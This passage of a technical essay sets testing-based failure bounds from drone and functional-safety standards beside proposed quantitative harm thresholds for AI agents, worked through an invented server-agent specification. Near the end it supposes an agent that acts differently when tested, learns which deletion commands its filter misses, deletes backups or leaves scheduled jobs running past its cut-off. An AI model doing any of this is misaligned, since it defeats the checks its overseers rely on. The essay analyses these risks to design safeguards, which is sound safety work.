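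Even a correct hourly rate could not yet be compared with the SIL figure, because the model puts every kind of failure into one state, while the SIL figure counts only dangerous failures of a particular safety function. If the vehicle fails 0.6 times an hour and one failure in a thousand happens because the function that stops it for people did not work, the relevant rate is 0.0006 per hour. Testers could record the cause of each failure with little extra work, and the model could then have a separate state for each cause, as Proma and colleagues suggest.

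To convert a probability per handover, delivery or overtaking manoeuvre into an hourly rate, an analyst must multiply it by the number of those episodes in an hour. To compare the result with the SORA ground target, the analyst must multiply again by the average number of deaths that each unsafe event causes.

### How many trials a bound needs

If a machine fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures in n trials can rule out, at 95% confidence, every p for which that probability is below 5%. The upper bound on p is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for large n is p ≈ 3/n because ln 20 ≈ 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

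| Limit to demonstrate | Clean trials or hours needed | Where a limit of this size occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100 | a test the size of the handover trials |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | losses of control per hour, SAIL III |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | losses of control per hour, SAIL IV |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | top of the SIL 2 hourly range |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | ASIL D |

Drone regulators apply the rule explicitly. EASA accepts 30, 300 and 3,000 flight hours without a failure for SAIL I, II and III, and considers the method infeasible for SAIL IV and above. *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methoology*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), adds 30,000 hours for SAIL 4 and rules the method out only above SAIL 5. A fleet of 100 drones that each fly eight hours a day would complete 30,000 hours in 38 days and three million hours in over ten years.

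The target determines the step from one level to the next. An operator at SAIL II may fly over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, the authority may allow flights over areas with up to 5,000. With ten times as many people below, a crash is about ten times as likely to kill someone, so the drone has to crash a tenth as often, and showing this takes ten times as many hours without a loss of control.

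Completing the test without a failure is also hard. A drone whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. The chance is 37% if its rate is a third of the limit and 74% if its rate is a tenth. A single failure in n trials raises the supported limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a test of three million trials would need 4.7 million to support the same limit. The CAA also requires the designer to find the cause of any loss of control, and if the design changes as a result, some or all of the earlier hours may no longer count.

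The test hours must also represent the intended use. EASA requires tests across the full range of intended operations, including the drone's operating limits, with the same maintenance and crew training as in those operations, so three thousand flights over a field in calm air do not support a claim about flights between buildings in gusty wind.

### Whether a model can replace the missing trials

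Few developers can run three million trials, but those who favour models point out that they seldom need to, because a rare accident usually requires several failures at once, each common enough to test. Suppose a vehicle has two separate systems for detecting people, each of which misses a person once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same person once in a million encounters. Showing this directly takes three million trials without a joint miss, but showing that each system misses no more than one person in 1,000 takes only 3,000 trials per system without a miss.

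Engineers have used this reasoning in fault trees for decades, and the standards accept it. In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* describes the ISO 26262 hardware figure as a calculated estimate. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list assessing safety integrity levels among the established uses of probabilistic model checking. The CAA's guidance also accepts that some software and electronics cannot be properly assessed through flight hours, and lists model checking among the analyses to use instead. The guidance probably means ordinary model checking, which establishes whether software can ever reach a bad state but gives no failure rate.

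The main objection is that the two detection systems may not fail independently. If the fog that blinds one also blinds the other in 1% of cases, both miss the same person about once in 100,000 encounters, ten times more often than the model predicts. To rule this out by testing, an engineer has to observe the second system on occasions when the first has failed. Showing that the second then fails at most once in 1,000 times takes 3,000 such occasions. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, collecting them takes three million encounters, so testing the systems separately no longer saves any work.

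Testers can shorten the testing by causing the first failure on purpose. The CAA calls for induced-failure tests of equipment that acts only after something else has broken, and EASA allows credit for them case by case while authorities work out the details. Switching off one detector 3,000 times is feasible and shows that the other works alone, but it doesn't show whether fog would have blinded both.

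The other objection is that a model contains only the failures that somebody thought of. The first model of the handover robot predicted a failure probability of 0.000005, but 12 of 100 handovers failed in the trials, about 24,000 times the predicted rate. Suppose an engineer computes a crash probability of 10⁻⁹ and is 99.9% sure that the model leaves out nothing important. If an omission would mean a true probability of 0.01, the remaining 0.1% of doubt contributes 10⁻⁵. The computed 10⁻⁹ is negligible by comparison, and calculating it more precisely would not help. As a crude safeguard against such optimism, IEC 61508 does not let the makers of a machine's ordinary control system claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for it, whatever they calculate, unless they developed it to the standard.

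Multiplying measured rates is sound when the causes are physically separate, as with separate power supplies or a mechanical brake that backs up an electronic one. It is weak when a small probability comes from an untested assumption or from an error that happened not to occur in the data. A reader can often tell which case applies by checking how many trials each input is based on and whether the result would still hold if there were a 1% chance of a shared cause.

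Most of the studies in the first table, however, computed probabilities of events that are not rare. A hundred new runs of the warehouse vehicle, each of nine transitions, would estimate its failure probability, predicted to be 0.201, to within about 0.08. That would test the model before anyone relied on it for a risk too small to observe.

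## What the precedents suggest for AI harm thresholds

A harm threshold for an AI system is the largest probability of a defined harm that its specification allows over a stated period. Like a bounded safety property, it needs an unsafe event, a time horizon and a probability bound. Since 2024, researchers have proposed such limits for AI systems far more general than a delivery robot, including agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions on a computer or in the physical world.

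### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that safety-critical AI systems need quantitative guarantees and that tests alone cannot supply them. They compared AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and deeper engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

The proposed guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier computes or bounds how well the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

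Model-checking studies already have the structure that Dalrymple and colleagues define formally. In their definition, a policy maps the history of observations and actions to probabilities for the next action. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the system qualifies if the verifier's result for that number lies in a permitted range. If the number is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps, and the permitted range is 0 to 0.01, the guarantee is P≤0.01 [F≤k unsafe] in PCTL, which Dalrymple and colleagues name as a possible specification language.

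They also grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Verifier levels run from 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. A model checker can reach level 9 by giving a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. However, the verifier's grade does not measure the accuracy of the world model. The first model of the handover robot BERT 2 predicted almost no failures, but 12 of 100 handovers failed.

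Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI system operate only with a proof that, for every starting condition in a defined family, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p%. The programme's first director set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), and The Next Web reported a budget of £59 million in *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

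### Numbers and periods in the proposals

Dalrymple's plan contains only one numerical limit on harm, which it gives as an example. The probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 10⁻⁴. The formula has no time horizon, although a more general form in the same document covers the period between two stated times.

Comparing the AI's actions with doing nothing sensibly excludes harm that would have happened anyway. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second will soon crash if its controller does nothing, so the formula would also exclude almost any crash the AI caused. For a vehicle, a better baseline would be a safe stop or a competent human driver.

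Dalrymple and colleagues would leave the acceptable level of risk to collective deliberation, but they do discuss the time horizon. An operator could deploy a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter horizon also makes the calculation easier.

ARIA has since changed its plans. In a new version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) describes specifications as claims in probabilistic temporal logic, such as an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This version also gives no number, and it leaves the people affected to decide how much risk is acceptable.

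*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) has the most detailed discussion of limits. It defines a risk threshold by the likelihood and severity of harm, and a capability threshold by what a model can do. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, but AI companies did not appear to have clear risk thresholds. That year, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could state as capabilities or as risk estimates.

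Koessler and colleagues suggest a 12-month period, which matches the business year. They point out that a shorter period needs a stricter limit, and that a 12-month period would miss harms such as biological weapons that take several years to develop. When the danger already exists, as with cyberattacks, they suggest limiting the increase in risk that AI causes.

The precedents provide limits from other industries but no specific limit for AI. In US aviation, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. When a risk falls between two such limits, many industries require operators to reduce it until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

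Robotics has had little influence on AI harm thresholds. Dalrymple and colleagues cite collision-avoidance guarantees in robotics as evidence that engineers routinely write safety specifications, and the first ARIA plan lists probabilistic shields among its possible techniques. Koessler and colleagues drew on aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping and hazardous materials. The robot studies would have been a poor source of numbers anyway, because most of their bounds were illustrative or had no stated justification. They are more useful as a guide to what a complete specification must contain.

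### A specimen specification

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle support tickets on its servers. The agent reads a ticket, runs commands and closes the ticket. One danger is that it permanently destroys customer records that nobody asked it to delete. The specification is

P≤0.0001 [F≤200 lost]

where "lost" is an absorbing state for records that the company cannot restore. The numbers are invented for illustration, but each item follows a precedent.

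| Item | Specimen | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe event | permanent loss of records that nobody asked to delete | the taxiing aircraft leaving the taxiway, an event that anyone can check afterwards |
| Episode | one ticket, at most 200 actions, after which the server cuts off the agent's access | the handover robot, which gives up after 100 seconds |
| Starting conditions | any ticket type on a fixed list, with a working backup; the worst case counts | Watson and colleagues' worst starting position, and Dalrymple's family of starting conditions |
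| Bound | 0.0001 per ticket | the IEC 61508 method of dividing a tolerable harm rate by a demand rate |
| Source of each probability | counts from tests of the agent, the command filter and the backup | the TaxiNet error counts of Păsăreanu and colleagues |
| Range of uncertainty | the highest value of each input that the tests do not rule out | Cleaveland and colleagues' intervals for detection rates |

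If the company handles 1,000 tickets a year and will tolerate one permanent loss in ten years, the bound is one loss in 10,000 tickets.

The threshold must also define an action. If a script of a thousand commands could count as one action, the limit of 200 actions would restrict very little. The specimen counts each command separately, which avoids the problem with the warehouse vehicle, whose transitions had no stated length.

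Records are lost only if the agent issues a wrong deletion command, a filter fails to block it, and the backup fails to restore the data. Testers can measure each of these separately. Each upper limit in the table has 98.3% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 95% confidence.

| Input | Test | Failures | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent issues a wrong deletion, per action | 20,000 actions on a copy of the servers | 10 | 0.00096 |
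| Filter misses a wrong deletion | 500 planted commands | 10 | 0.038 |
| Backup fails to restore the data | 600 restorations | 0 | 0.0068 |

Multiplying the upper limits gives a risk of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per action, or 0.00005 per ticket. This is half the bound, so the agent passes. Using the observed frequencies instead would give a risk of zero, because no restoration failed in the tests. Showing directly that the agent meets the bound would take 30,000 tickets without a loss, or 30 years of the company's work.

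The calculation assumes the three failures are independent. If the agent can reach the backup server, it may delete the backup along with the records. If this happened in one of every ten wrong deletions that got past the filter, the upper figure would be 0.0007 per ticket, seven times the bound. Testers should therefore let the agent make its mistakes with its normal access rights and then try to restore the data. Drone regulators ask for similar induced-failure tests of backup equipment. A backup the agent cannot reach would be better still.

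The 20,000 actions may also come from only a few hundred tickets. If so, as with the many pictures from each of the braking car's approaches, the testers should base the interval on the number of tickets that contained a wrong deletion.

### A billion episodes

A limit that suits one company may be far too loose for a widely used product. At 0.0001 per ticket, a billion tickets would lead to 100,000 permanent losses. For a sufficiently serious harm, a developer might want the probability of even one occurrence in a billion episodes to be below 0.01.

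The probability that at least one episode causes harm is at most the sum of the probabilities for all the episodes. If each of the 10⁹ episodes has probability p of causing harm, keeping that sum at or below 0.01 requires p to be at most 10⁻¹¹. This limit is sufficient whether or not the episodes are independent. If they are independent, the exact limit is 1.005 × 10⁻¹¹, so the simpler limit is only about 0.5% stricter than necessary.

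| Episodes | Limit per episode for a total of 0.01 | Harm-free test episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹¹ | 300 billion |

The last column uses the rule of three. At every scale, the developer would need 300 times as many test episodes as the product will have in use.

Copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses, so they may fail together. In an extreme case, there is a 0.01 probability that the model has a flaw that causes harm in every episode. Over a billion episodes, the probability of at least one harm is then 0.01, exactly at the limit, but the expected number of harmful episodes is ten million. A harm threshold for many copies should therefore also limit the expected number of harmful episodes. The limit of 10⁻¹¹ per episode limits both quantities, because the expected number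 over a billion episodes is then at most 0.01, and the probability of at least one harm cannot exceed the expected number.

Safeguards in series could meet the 10⁻¹¹ limit if their failures were independent, but a shared cause, such as fog that blinds two detectors at once, would invalidate that calculation. If a shared cause defeated every safeguard once in ten million episodes, the risk would be 10⁻⁷ per episode, 10,000 times the limit.

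A more promising approach is to reduce the number of episodes in which the harm is possible. If only one episode in 10,000 gives the agent access to dangerous equipment or data, 100,000 of the billion episodes carry the risk, and the limit for each is 10⁻⁷. This is still very strict, but for the other episodes the developer only has to show that the access control works. The control should preferably be a simple mechanism outside the AI system.

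The total of 0.01 also needs a defined set of harms and a time period. If ten kinds of harm share it equally, the limit for each falls to 10⁻¹² per episode. Koessler and colleagues cite a precedent for a combined limit from US rocket launches, where regulators replaced three separate limits of 30 × 10⁻⁶ with one of 10⁻⁴. If the billion episodes take a year and the total resets each year, the probability of at least one harm over ten years could reach about 0.10.

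### Episodes without an end

Most of the robot models had a natural end, but an AI agent may run for weeks, keep notes for its next session and start other agents. Cutting off its access after 200 actions stops it from issuing commands, but a program it has scheduled will keep running. "Finished" is therefore not an absorbing state, and a model that treats it as one leaves out some of the risk.

One remedy is to end the system's activity at the time bound by resetting the machine, cancelling scheduled jobs and withdrawing passwords. Where this is impractical, the system could use the backup controller described in Dalrymple's plan. Before each action, a verifier checks that the backup could very probably still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. For the server agent, this could mean permitting only changes that can be undone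 by restoring a saved copy of the server. It would not work for an action such as sending confidential records to a stranger, because no backup controller can retrieve them.

### Harm after the horizon

An agent can also cause harm long after its last action. It might introduce a security flaw into a program at action 150, and a criminal might exploit that flaw six months later. This would not violate the specimen property, even if the criminal destroyed every record. A short horizon can make a system look safe when the danger is only delayed, as with the underwater robot that keeps postponing its return to the surface.

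Extending the horizon to a year would require a model of everything that might happen to the program in that time. It is usually easier to count an earlier event as unsafe, such as releasing unreviewed code. European drone rules similarly limit the probability that a drone leaves its permitted airspace, since this comes before most harm to people outside it. The bound on the earlier event then has to reflect how often that event leads to harm, which requires separate data.

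### Missing failure data

An airbag supplier has failure rates for its chips, but developers of advanced AI systems have little data from past incidents. Koessler and colleagues therefore expect risk estimates to depend mostly on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. They recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. In the specimen, the useful near misses are the wrong deletions that the filter blocks, which happen often enough to be counted.

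Such data can quickly go out of date because a new version of the model may have a different error rate, just as a change to a drone's design can invalidate some of its earlier test hours. The filter and the backup can stay the same across versions, so their records can build up for years. This is a good reason to base as much of the safety argument as possible on the filter and the backup.

Koessler and colleagues also warn that a numerical limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They suggest that outside assessors estimate separate steps of a risk instead of the total, which makes the result harder to steer. This approach suits the specimen because different teams could test the agent, the filter and the backup.

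### An agent that responds to its limits

Unlike a rotor, which fails at the same rate whether or not engineers are testing it, an AI agent might behave differently if it can tell a test from real use. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as a reason why testing alone cannot rule out a system that deliberately deceives its evaluators. If the agent did behave differently, the 10 wrong deletions in 20,000 test actions could not be used to predict what it does on the real servers.

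An agent might also learn which commands the filter misses, perhaps without intending harm, because those commands work. If the filter missed all of the agent's wrong deletions, the upper figure for the specimen would rise from 0.00005 to 0.0013 per ticket. In the worst case, the agent tries a wrong deletion at every action. Even if the filter still misses only 3.8% of them, the probability of a permanent loss is about 0.05, or 500 times the bound.

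This worst case is the model checker's maximum over all policies. If the model of the safeguards is correct, a system that meets the bound in this case is safe whatever policy the agent follows. Few useful agents would meet the bound this way. A developer who assumes a lower rate of wrong actions is relying on evidence about the agent's behaviour, and the specification should state this assumption next to the bound.

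### The world model and its critics

The taxiing aircraft's model has five positions and three headings, whereas an agent with internet access can affect people and machines that no modeller has listed. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he doubted that software could get models and starting data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world. He considered these limits well known to engineers and was puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification had mostly dismissed them.

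Hatfield-Dodds (2024) took a milder position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and favours a mix of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

Dalrymple and colleagues answered the objection that the world is too complex by noting that the world model can include its own uncertainty. The model can represent human behaviour, for example, as a set of possibilities, and the verifier then checks the specification against each one. An MDP treats an unknown environment the same way, and the method does not require predicting people exactly. But a wider set of possibilities gives a looser bound, as with the cruise controller whose computed collision risk grew with the horizon. If the model allows for everything a person might do, every useful agent could fail the specification.

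In their simplest example of model uncertainty, the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, so a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the specimen's 200 actions, an ε of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would be enough for model error alone to use up the whole bound of 0.0001. Showing that ε is no larger than that would take six million observed steps without a model error.

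They also argued that the most worrying loss-of-control scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which requires a fairly predictable world. If the AI can predict the world well enough to be dangerous, people should be able to build a good enough model of it. This reply is only partly convincing. An agent can try several ways to cause harm and needs only one to work, whereas a guarantee has to cover them all. An agent can also succeed by reacting to what happens, without being able to calculate in advance how likely each outcome is. The argument does not apply to accidents, which need no plan.

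Their last reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is the best reason to write a specification like the specimen. An engineer can look at the table and object that the agent has access to the backups. A general assurance that the agent is safe would give the engineer no such specific claim to dispute. But making the assumptions explicit does not justify much confidence in the final 0.00005.

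In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argued that deploying artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is. The comparison supports requiring quantitative bounds, but the bounds for drugs come largely from clinical trials, so a company that wants a comparable bound for an AI agent would still need to observe the agent in conditions like those of its intended use.

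ARIA's recent changes reduce the disagreement. Ammann reports that faster AI progress led the programme to move £18 million from training AI models to tools for modelling and verification, and that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where Dickson's objection is weakest because a programming language does have complete rules. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

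Even software runs on physical machines, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. A proof could show that the server agent's filter blocks every command on a given list, but not that the list contains every command that destroys records, so the company would still need the planted-command test.

For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, mainly by helping companies decide where to set capability thresholds. A company that exceeded a risk threshold could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. The specimen could work the same way. A result above 0.0001 would stop the agent's release until the company had fixed a safeguard or found an error in the model. A result below it would permit a trial on a few hundred tickets, in which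 the company would count every wrong deletion and every command that got past the filter.
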